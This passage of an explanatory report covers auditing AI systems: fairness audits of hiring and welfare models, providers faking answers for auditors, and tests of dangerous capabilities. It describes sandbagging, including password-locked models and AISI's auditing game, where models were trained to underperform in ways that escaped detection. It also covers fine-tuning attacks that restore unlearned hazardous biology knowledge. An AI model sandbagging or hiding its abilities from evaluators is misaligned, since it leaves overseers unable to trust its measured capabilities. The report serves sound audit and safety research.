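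An auditor with only scores, race and costs would have passed this software. Casper and colleagues warn that test data can reinforce a dataset's biases, which would have happened here if an auditor had tested cost predictions against cost. The illness records revealed the disparity, and the training target explained its source. An auditor could have learned from the weights how the software combined patients' records into a prediction, but not that cost was a poor measure of need.

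### Code from pymetrics and a model from Rotterdam

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of pymetrics, a company that used online games to screen job applicants. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each job and checked it against the four-fifths rule before use. The auditors, computer scientists at Northeastern University, worked with the company's source code, data and staff. They examined whether the code performed the check correctly, and whether a mistake or a dishonest employee could bypass it. They concluded that the company had implemented the check properly.

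The auditors could have used queries to check whether one model passed the four-fifths rule, but not whether pymetrics would also test the next model. They needed the code and the company's cooperation to assess its testing process. That cooperation also weakened their independence, because pymetrics paid for the audit and several pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper. The auditors did not examine whether the games predicted performance at work, so they couldn't tell whether the models selected qualified men and women at equal rates.

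Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED had more access to a model that the city of Rotterdam had used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes how they obtained the model file and its training data. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' assessments. The city had trained it on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated.

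With the model file, the journalists could run the model as often as they liked, changing one detail about a person to see how the risk score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it. A query service without a usage limit would have allowed the same experiment. But the list of inputs showed at once that the model used sex directly, and the training data showed which combinations of details occurred among real people. Without the training data, the journalists might have tested impossible combinations.

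Even with this much access, the journalists could not measure true-positive rates for the whole city, because the city knew whether people had broken the rules only if it had investigated them. If its investigators had looked harder at some groups than at others, they would have found more violations in those groups, and the model would have learned that pattern. To measure these rates, the journalists would have needed investigations of randomly chosen recipients.

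### Language models that screen résumés

Language models are harder to audit because the same model can serve thousands of employers, each with its own prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a model that looks fair with a simple prompt stays fair with a realistic one. They took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names to suggest Black or white and male or female candidates, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

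With the simple prompt, four models with published weights showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and text about its culture from its public careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. Details from Meta's careers page produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Any bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

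The effect of the context depended on the prompt in ways an auditor could not have predicted. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the bias, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The written reasoning did not reveal the cause. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

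Karvonen and Marks found all of this with queries. Beyond what a standard test requires, they needed to know what kind of prompt an employer would use. They took this information from public websites, but a real employer's prompt may be confidential. An auditor who cannot see that prompt may test the simple version and pass a model that discriminates in use. The prompts Karvonen and Marks used were also incomplete, since most lacked detailed job descriptions.

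They used internal access to reduce the bias. For each model with published weights, they averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and did the same for men and women. The difference between two such averages gives a direction *u* in the space of activations. They then edited every activation *v* as the model ran:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average for men lies at 3 and the average for women at 1, the edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction and leaves its other components unchanged. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks could not try the edit on the commercial models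 because it requires access to the activations.

The edit also helped explain a bias. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. The edit, which Karvonen and Marks had built from a separate dataset about race, reduced this bias. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college rather than responding to its prestige or location, although the editing direction might also capture other things that correlate with race.

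### Later tests of the same biases

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) have since found biases in hiring without any internal access. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, they automated the search, using the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. A language model proposed features that might affect a decision and rewrote each résumé to add or remove them, and the researchers compared the decisions with a statistical test. All seven models they tested favoured women, Black candidates or both in at least one version of the test, by about 3 to 5 points.

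This method helps an auditor who does not know which groups to compare. It also revealed that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking candidates, a possibility earlier manual tests had not covered. But speaking Spanish may be a real qualification, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a preference is unfair. The method also leaves out any bias stated openly in a model's reasoning, so it is not a complete fairness audit.

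Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a much larger test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sending 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white candidates. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. The nine models' gaps are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found, but most are far smaller. Gao and colleagues gave the models the firm's name and the job's title and location, but no text on company culture. Their models and prompts also differed from Karvonen and Marks's in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context.

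The direction of bias is not the same everywhere. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a bias towards women in five models in a Japanese setting, which persisted when the prompt told the model to disregard names and gender. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models tended to favour résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian women. Removing names would not have fixed this, because the résumés had none and the models could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies. An auditor who tested only for the American pattern would have missed this bias.

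### Whether data matter more than weights

These cases mostly support the claim that fairness audits need data more than weights. If Northpointe had given ProPublica the complete COMPAS formula but nobody had supplied criminal records, the journalists could have worked out how each answer raised the score, but not how many people rated high risk went on to reoffend. The hospital audit also depended on records of illness. Cen and Alur argue that access to a developer's whole training process is often unnecessary, partly because auditors cannot design a new test around the details of every system.

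One exception arises when the auditor has to explain a disparity. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, studied 29 models across 177 occupations. Models with alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. To find the cause, the researchers compared ten of these models with their versions from before this training. The training had increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%.

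An auditor with only the finished models could not have made that comparison. But the percentages make the change look larger than it was, because the earlier versions barely responded to anything in an application. Alignment training also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to that weight, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

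Wang and colleagues could also read the alignment data of one model family, Olmo 3. In the safety portion, material supporting the equal standing of disabled people was 34% less common than the equivalent for gender and 40% less common than for race. The activations showed a similar pattern: alignment training shifted disability towards rejection in the later layers and shifted gender and race towards selection. The training data is therefore a plausible cause of the penalty, but confirming this would require changing the data, retraining the model and checking whether the penalty changed.

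Another possible exception is a bias that does not yet affect decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) tested three small models with published weights for such a bias. It used the difference between activations for sentences by self-described experts and novices to measure how the model represented a person's competence. Pushing the activations towards "expert" raised one model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them towards "novice" lowered it to 24.8%. The measure of competence differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates showed no significant difference, so an auditor using only queries would have found nothing wrong.

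This evidence is weaker than it looks. Fuentes and Mueller used only 111 résumés, so they could easily have missed a gap as large as the one Gao and colleagues found with 24,024 pairs. If each résumé provided two racial comparisons and about 6% of those produced different decisions, the margin of error would be roughly ±3 percentage points. The internal measure also worked badly for one of the three models, Llama-3-8B, which often gave higher competence scores to the candidates it rejected. For a separate experiment with professional questions, the paper's text reports racial differences in the internal measure, but a figure caption says differences by race and gender were not significant.

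If the internal differences are real, they could warn an auditor that a model may discriminate under a prompt that nobody has tried. Karvonen and Marks showed that such prompts exist. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that unusual prompts or further training could expose the hidden bias, but they did not test whether their measure predicts where that happens. Until someone tests this, an auditor who finds such a difference has a reason to test more prompts, but no proof that the model treats anyone unfairly.

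## When a company changes its answers for the auditor

The audits in the previous section mostly trusted the systems' answers. But a company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them with a fairer model than the one its customers get. Researchers call this fairwashing. A company could similarly cheat on a safety test by applying stricter filters to the auditor's account. Separately, some models behave differently when tested without the company intending it.

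### How few answers a company has to change

Suppose an employer's model selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor sends all 2,000 applications through an interface the employer set up for the audit. The employer runs its usual model, changes 100 of the women's rejections to interviews and returns the results. The auditor sees 400 selections in each group and calculates a ratio of 1.0, while the live model still selects 300 women. To pass the four-fifths rule, the employer would need to change only 20 answers, or 1% of the total.

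Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for the minimum number of changes. If *d* is the true gap between the groups' selection rates, ε is the largest gap the auditor allows, and *n* is the size of the smaller group in the audit, the company must change at least

*m* = (|*d*| − ε) × *n*

answers, rounded up, because each change moves one group's rate by at most 1/*n*. In the example, hiding the whole gap takes 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 changes. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women it takes 20, and hiding a single percentage point takes two. Audits that include few members of one group are the easiest to fake.

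Companies often know when an audit is happening, because regulators usually have to announce it. Reuters (2025) described a comparable case from internal documents at Meta. Japanese regulators were checking for scam advertisements by searching Meta's public ad library. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta responded that it had removed the ads from its platforms too, so users saw fewer scams. This case didn't involve changing an AI model, but the regulators' searches no longer returned a fair sample of the ads on the platform.

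A company that chooses which records an auditor sees can mislead the auditor without changing any answers. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines audits in which the company supplies the data for the impact ratio. If the employer left 250 rejected women out of the file, the auditor would see 300 selections among 750 women, which is 40%, the same as for men. Rerunning the model would reproduce every answer in the file, so the auditor needs the full list of applicants to catch the omission.

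### Switching models after the audit

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, analysed a company that answers honestly during the audit and changes its model afterwards. They assume that it must stand by the answers it gave, since the auditor could repeat a query. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model the company could switch to, while keeping those answers, has a gap close to the auditor's estimate:

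|gap of *h* − estimated gap| ≤ ε, for every permitted model *h* that agrees with the recorded answers

They also assume that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses. Suppose the employer ranks 1,000 applicants by a test score and selects everyone above a cut-off. The auditor can find the cut-off in about 10 queries by querying the middle applicant, then the middle applicant in whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. After that, the employer can't change any of its 1,000 decisions without contradicting an earlier answer or using a different type of model. Ten random queries would usually leave the employer free to change some decisions.

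This advantage disappears if the model can fit any pattern of answers, because one answer then reveals nothing about the others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that the gaps still open to such a company span a range of width

2 − (share of group 1 audited) − (share of group 2 audited)

Suppose the auditor queries 500 men and 500 women, and the model selects 200 from each group. The employer could later select all 500 remaining men and none of the remaining women, giving selection rates of 70% for men and 20% for women, or do the reverse. The difference between the two rates can therefore be anywhere from -0.5 to 0.5, a range with a width of 1. This width depends only on how many people in each group the auditor checks, so carefully chosen queries do no better than random ones. An auditor who doesn't know the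 type of model is in the same position, because any pattern of answers is possible.

Random sampling still measures the gap on the day of the audit, but it does little to limit what the company does next. The worst case is also unrealistic, since an employer that selected every unaudited man would have a useless hiring tool. Godinot and Le Merrer's team extends the proof to models that cannot fit everything, but their lower bound is never above zero when the two groups are the same size. Their experiments are more informative. With 10% of each dataset audited, linear models left a company very little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets, but tree-based models, which are common in practice, left almost the maximum room on two of the three datasets.

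Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a larger audit helps. For two groups of equal size *s*, a company with an unrestricted model can increase the gap by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *B* is the number of queries and *N* is the number of decisions the company would like to change. If the audited model selects 400 men and 400 women, an employer that wants to favour men would change 600 men's rejections and 400 women's selections, so *N* is 1,000. After 400 perfectly chosen queries, it could still create a gap of 60 percentage points. When Verma and colleagues tested real types of model, the increases were smaller than this bound, but larger audits did not eliminate them.

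An auditor can respond by sending new queries whenever the model changes, which requires continuing access and notice of changes. Repeating the old queries would only show whether the company has kept its earlier answers. Even that check is weak for a language model, because its answers to the same query vary even when the company hasn't manipulated them.

### Comparing the audit interface with the live product

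Yan and Zhang assume that the company answers honestly during the audit, but the employer that changed 100 rejections did not. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor with only the company's interface can't detect manipulation if the altered answers meet the fairness threshold. The company can return exactly the answers a fair model would have given, so more queries don't help.

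One solution is to compare the company's answers with a second source that the company does not control, such as the live product as ordinary users see it. Researchers made this kind of comparison during the 2024 European Parliament elections and found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. A discrepancy does not prove deception, because it can also come from a technical fault.

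In the hiring example, the auditor could ask applicants what decision they actually received. If the auditor can link each decision to the corresponding answer from the audit interface without error, a single contradiction is enough to show that the employer changed its answers. The table shows how many of the 1,000 women the auditor would have to check at random.

| Impact ratio shown to the auditor | Women's answers changed | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
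|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | about 140 |
| 0.90 | 60 | about 50 |
| 1.00 | 100 | about 30 |

Matching is rarely perfect. In the experiment by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the audit interface listed each person's gender but the live product showed only a name, so the auditor had to guess gender from first names. The guesses were right 94.2% of the time. The live model, which predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, had an impact ratio of 0.24. The simulated company could pass the 0.80 threshold by changing 32% of women's negative results. The reported chance of detection was 70% with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, and 100% with about 340.

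The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. In 127 checks, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches from wrong guesses alone. According to the formula, the dishonest company would produce about 43, and an auditor would almost never confuse the two. Smaller manipulations are much harder to detect. The employer in the example changed 5% of all its answers, which would raise the expected mismatches from 7 to 13. With 127 checks, an auditor who sampled both men and women would catch this only about half the time.

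The comparison fails if the company recognises the auditor on the live product as well. Auditors can make this less likely by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users. They must also estimate the normal rate of mismatches from independent data, because a company that supplies the estimate can inflate it to hide its changes. Some systems, such as a bank's internal credit model, have no public interface. To check the bank's model, an auditor would need customers' decision letters or a way to submit applications that the bank can't distinguish from real ones.

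### Labelled data that the company has not seen

An auditor without a live source may have examples whose correct answers are already known. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) uses such examples to look for the errors that faked fairness can introduce. The employer's real model makes 340 errors in 2,000 decisions, or 17%, because it rejects 270 qualified applicants and selects 70 unqualified ones. If the employer picks 100 of the 700 rejected women at random and reports them as selected, only about 17 will be qualified, and the error rate will rise to about 20%. An auditor who knows that competent models err at most 18% of the time would have grounds for suspicion.

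But faked fairness doesn't always reduce accuracy. The employer could choose the women its model ranked just below the cut-off, and if more than half of them were qualified, the error rate would fall. In the mathematical analysis, the auditor's chance of detecting the deception depends on the size of the gap between the groups in the correct answers, relative to the error rate the auditor tolerates. If there is no such gap, the auditor can't detect a company that changes as few answers as possible.

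The auditor must also keep the labelled data private. A company that knows the correct answers can work out responses that are fair and accurate enough to pass the audit. Public datasets therefore offer no protection, even if the company has never trained on them.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. To simulate the cheating, they applied standard methods for making a model fairer to only the answers the auditor would see. A company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As they increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries, the amount a company could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings they plotted, which was recognising whether someone was smiling. Models make few mistakes on this task, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In harder tasks such as hiring, even models that haven't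 been manipulated make many mistakes, and a company can hide its changes among them.

### Hiding which queries count

Godinot and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper that the company answer a large set of queries while the auditor reads only a random part of it. A cryptographic technique prevents the company from learning which part. The auditor includes a few canaries, which are queries whose live answers the auditor already knows, and catches the company if it has changed any of them. For *k* canaries, the chance of detection is

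1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)ᵏ

where *m*/*n* is the share of answers the company has changed and *q* is the chance that it fails to recognise a canary. If it has changed 5% of its answers and *q* is 0.8, 20 canaries give the auditor a 56% chance.

Secrecy makes the company change a larger share of its answers, because it needs a safety margin in case the random part looks worse than the whole. In simulations with three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The simulations assume the company changes enough answers to be at least 80% sure of passing, but a company willing to take more risk could change fewer. When the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries.

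The company can still run a fairer model on the whole set, and only the canaries would reveal it. The method therefore makes a small amount of live data more useful, but an auditor with no live data gains little.

### Tests for a substituted model

With language models, an auditor may also need to know whether a provider's interface serves the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might cut costs by storing the weights less precisely, sending a random share of requests to a cheaper model, or recognising standard test questions and using the advertised model only for those. The last method uses the same trick as fairwashing to hide poor quality.

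*Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposes comparing two samples of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution. Suppose the real model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and a substitute does so 50%. The auditor needs about 390 answers from each source for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If only one request in ten goes to the substitute, the rates are 60% and 59%, and the auditor needs about 38,000 answers from each. Practical tests get more information from each answer because they compare whole texts over many prompts, but partial substitution is still much harder to detect than full substitution.

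*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. At one of them, the answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing would not certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the answers collected. An auditor investigating the original provider would have the further problem that the provider also controls the official answers.

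Honest providers can fail such tests too, because they run the same model with different settings. One is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this by looking for individual responses that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. According to the paper, other tests that tolerate the same legitimate settings have no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Its test detected one at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 cases tested, and wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. At that rate, a regulator testing 100 honest providers could wrongly accuse about seven of them.

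None of these tests directly measures fairness. A provider could serve the advertised model and still change a few hiring decisions after the model makes them. A test could also detect a substitute model that treats groups no differently from the advertised one.

### Weights for the wrong model

White-box access does not solve the problem, because a company can hand over the wrong weights. The employer could train a fairer model, give it to the auditor and keep using the old one. The auditor could inspect every weight and activation and correctly conclude that the supplied model is fair, but learn nothing about the model used on real applicants. De facto white-box access has the same weakness, since the company decides which model to put behind the interface.

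With the weights, the auditor can compare the supplied model with the live system by running it on applications from people who have shared the decisions they received, and counting the mismatches. To interpret them, the auditor also needs to know the live system's settings and any rules applied after the model's output. Otherwise, the company could blame a mismatch on a manual review or a recent update. Cryptographic methods can prove that particular weights produced a particular answer, but the proof has to cover the answers customers receive as well as those the auditor receives.

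## Fine-tuning and unrestricted models in dangerous-capability tests

Even when a company supplies the right model and does not alter its answers, a failed test is hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 hacking tasks and it completes 12. The model may be unable to do the other 88, but it may also have refused some of them, the auditor may have written poor prompts, or the model may have been sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

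A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs an upper bound, the most that a capable attacker could get out of it. Auditors try to approach that bound by drawing out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A score that stays low after strong elicitation is better evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can attack small, poorly secured company networks once it has access to them. The blogger thezvi quotes this judgment in *Claude Opus 5*, along with AISI's finding that Opus 5 performed modestly worse than Anthropic's Mythos 5. Better prompts could not overturn the judgment about small networks, but they could change the comparison if they helped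 one model more than the other.

### Reasons for a failed task

Refusals lower a score in a simple way. If a model refuses a share *r* of the tasks and completes a share *s* of those it attempts, then

score = (1 − *r*) × *s*

In the example, if the model refused 40 tasks and completed 12 of the other 60, *r* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2. A version that refused nothing would score about 20%, provided the refused tasks are no harder than the rest. The auditor can count open refusals in the transcripts, but an attempt made without full effort is hard to distinguish from a failure due to lack of ability.

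Each explanation for a failure calls for a different kind of access:

| Possible reason | Access that tests it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocked the request or the answer | Filters switched off | The model completes the task |
| The model refused | A helpful-only model | The model completes the task instead of declining |
| The prompts or tools were poor | More time and queries, and the developer's own prompts and tools | The score rises with better ones |
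| The model was sandbagging | Fine-tuning on examples of the task | The score jumps after a few examples |
| The model has the skill, but nobody can write good examples | Training with a custom objective that rewards success | The score rises as training reinforces successful attempts |
| The model lacks the skill | All of the above | The score stays low throughout |

Filters can hide most of a model's ability. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over when Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request. Fable 5 therefore scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher than both. An auditor testing Fable 5 with its filters on would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

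Testing a helpful-only model can show whether the released model could do a task it refuses, which the refusals alone don't reveal. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the released model refused to run harmful influence campaigns, and the helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run one autonomously.

In fine-tuning on examples, the simpler method, the auditor supplies good answers and training makes the model more likely to write similar ones. With a custom objective, the auditor can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An interface that accepts only example answers does not allow reinforcement learning.

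### Recovering skills that researchers have hidden

To test whether fine-tuning reveals hidden skills, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained such models on two sets of answers. Answers to questions that included a password came from a strong model, and answers to the other questions came from a much weaker one. The trained models performed well only when the prompt included the password. The researchers could then try to recover the skills without the password and compare the results with the models' full performance.

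Researchers trained models to hide their skill at programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because one correct letter gives the model much less to learn from than a page of working. At explaining errors in code, the fine-tuned models still performed well below the level they reached with the password.

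The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Many of the good ones came from GPT-4, which was far stronger than the locked models. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weak model instead, the locked model outperformed the weak one but often remained far below its own full performance, no matter how many examples it was trained on. An auditor testing one of the most capable models has no stronger model to supply examples, and for some dangerous tasks few people could write a good one. The researchers point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model, which could have underestimated Claude 3's abilities.

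Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but the model must sometimes succeed by itself. In one version of the experiment, the model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed, about 32 of those 64 will be correct, so training has something to reinforce. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance that a whole round contains no success is

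0.999^640 ≈ 53%

and nearly all of the 64 answers will be wrong. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in programming and code criticism when the locked model started from a reasonable level. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate one that was very bad at it.

Training on examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But training on subjects that were never locked did little to unlock the locked ones. That makes it risky to test a model for sandbagging on a dangerous task by training it on a harmless one.

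### AISI's sandbagging audit game

These experiments measured how much skill fine-tuning recovers from a model known to be hiding it. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied this harder problem at AISI with researchers from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

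Two of the models were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. Both were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the red team had trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless given a password. Oak's password was an unusual indentation in the description of its tools. The other three models were not sandbagging, but the red team had trained two of them to behave oddly, such as by switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger.

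In the first phase, the blue team could query the models, change their prompts and inspect their activations, but could not train them. With a limit of 160 person-hours, it judged only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was safe to deploy.

Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to match the small model's probabilities for each next token. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered eight and the small model answered six. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. An auditor who saw only the answers given without the password would have thought both models were bad at counting.

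The second phase allowed fine-tuning and another 80 person-hours. For each task it tried, the blue team trained a model repeatedly on one successful transcript from a stronger Claude model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of Maple, the honest model that switched languages, and cleared it.

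But the blue team wrongly cleared Oak, which it had correctly accused before. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, and training on other tasks had not improved Oak's hacking score. This fits the earlier finding that examples from unlocked subjects do little to unlock a locked one. The team's final score was two correct judgments out of five, slightly worse than the average of two and a half expected from coin flips.

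The researchers continued testing after the game, when they knew the answers. The table combines both sets of results.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised moderate suspicion of Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points but did little for Cedar | Often produced similar or larger gains |
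| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement | No improvement |
| Training on one example of the same task | Recovered the full hidden skill of both models | Some false alarms, including a 10-point gain on science questions |
| Training on a different task | Worked on Cedar but not Oak | Raised one score of the trusted small model by 10 points |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Small, inconsistent gains | Not tested, but unlocked versions of Cedar and Oak also gained |

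Detectors that read activations also gave a useful signal on Cedar, although the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on it.

Some developers still rely partly on transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a check on 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for refusals, deliberate errors and signs that the model had considered either. This could catch a model that reasons openly about underperforming, but it would probably miss one like Cedar, which had learned to fail without mentioning it.

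Training a model not to refuse is a poor substitute for training it on the task itself. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), recovered hidden skills through training, but often with examples much closer to the test questions. They also warn that training against open refusals could teach a model to underperform covertly. A helpful-only model, which has been trained not to refuse, can therefore still get misleadingly low scores.

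### Gains that go beyond the hidden skill

An auditor could use a jump after fine-tuning to estimate how much a model was hiding, but the estimate may be much too high. A simple measure of recovery is

(score after training − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

A result of 1 means that training recovered exactly what the password unlocks. On the hacking challenges, the password raised Oak's score by 13 percentage points, while training on one example raised it by 35. The result is 35/13, or about 2.7, so most of the gain from training came from something other than the locked skill. Training may have taught Oak to use its tools better, for example.

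The testing procedure probably added to the gain. The blue team trained on the single example many times, tested versions saved along the way, and kept the one with the highest score. The hacking test had 78 challenges, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of several such scores tends to be partly luck. An auditor could avoid this by choosing the version on one set of tasks and measuring it on another.

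The largest gains came in tic-tac-toe, where training took most models close to 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in its one example. Its score after training was almost no evidence of how well the model had played before.

False alarms matter only if the auditor wants to know whether a model was sandbagging. An auditor who wants to know what an attacker could do with the model after a little training needs the higher score, whatever caused it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing any sandbagging through training, which is easier than detecting it.

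The researchers caution that their result may not carry over to models that choose to sandbag for their own reasons. The red team built the sandbagging in directly, and a locked behaviour of this kind may be easier to remove than a strategy. A model that recognised that it was being trained could perform well until training ended, or fail so consistently that reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce. The final game also had only two sandbagging models and one blue team, which is too few to calculate a reliable detection rate.

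### Predicting prompt attacks by modifying a model

Modifying a model during testing is useful even when no outsider can modify it, if the changes reveal weaknesses that people will later exploit through prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had all gone through "unlearning", which is training meant to remove a particular kind of knowledge, in this case biology with dangerous uses. The study tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations.

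The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge, where guessing earns about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

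Fine-tuning showed that the model still had most of the knowledge after representation rerouting, even though the method had appeared to work almost perfectly in tests that used only prompts. The fine-tuning took at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights, and for six of the eight unlearning methods a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper attack resistance withstood fine-tuning better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model could barely hold a conversation.

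On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI then tried a private attack that most of the researchers had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gave a fairly reliable upper bound on what prompts could achieve, but on the other five models it would have falsely reassured auditors because the private attack did better.

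Modification helped less in predicting exactly how vulnerable a model would be. Predictions from four prompt attacks had a 0.77 correlation with the worst case under prompts. When Che and colleagues allowed a mix of prompt attacks and modifications, the correlation rose to 0.83. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation each explains, about 59% and 69%. Fine-tuning also tended to beat prompts in a smaller test on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. But all nine came from one small Llama model, so a much larger model might behave differently.

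### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

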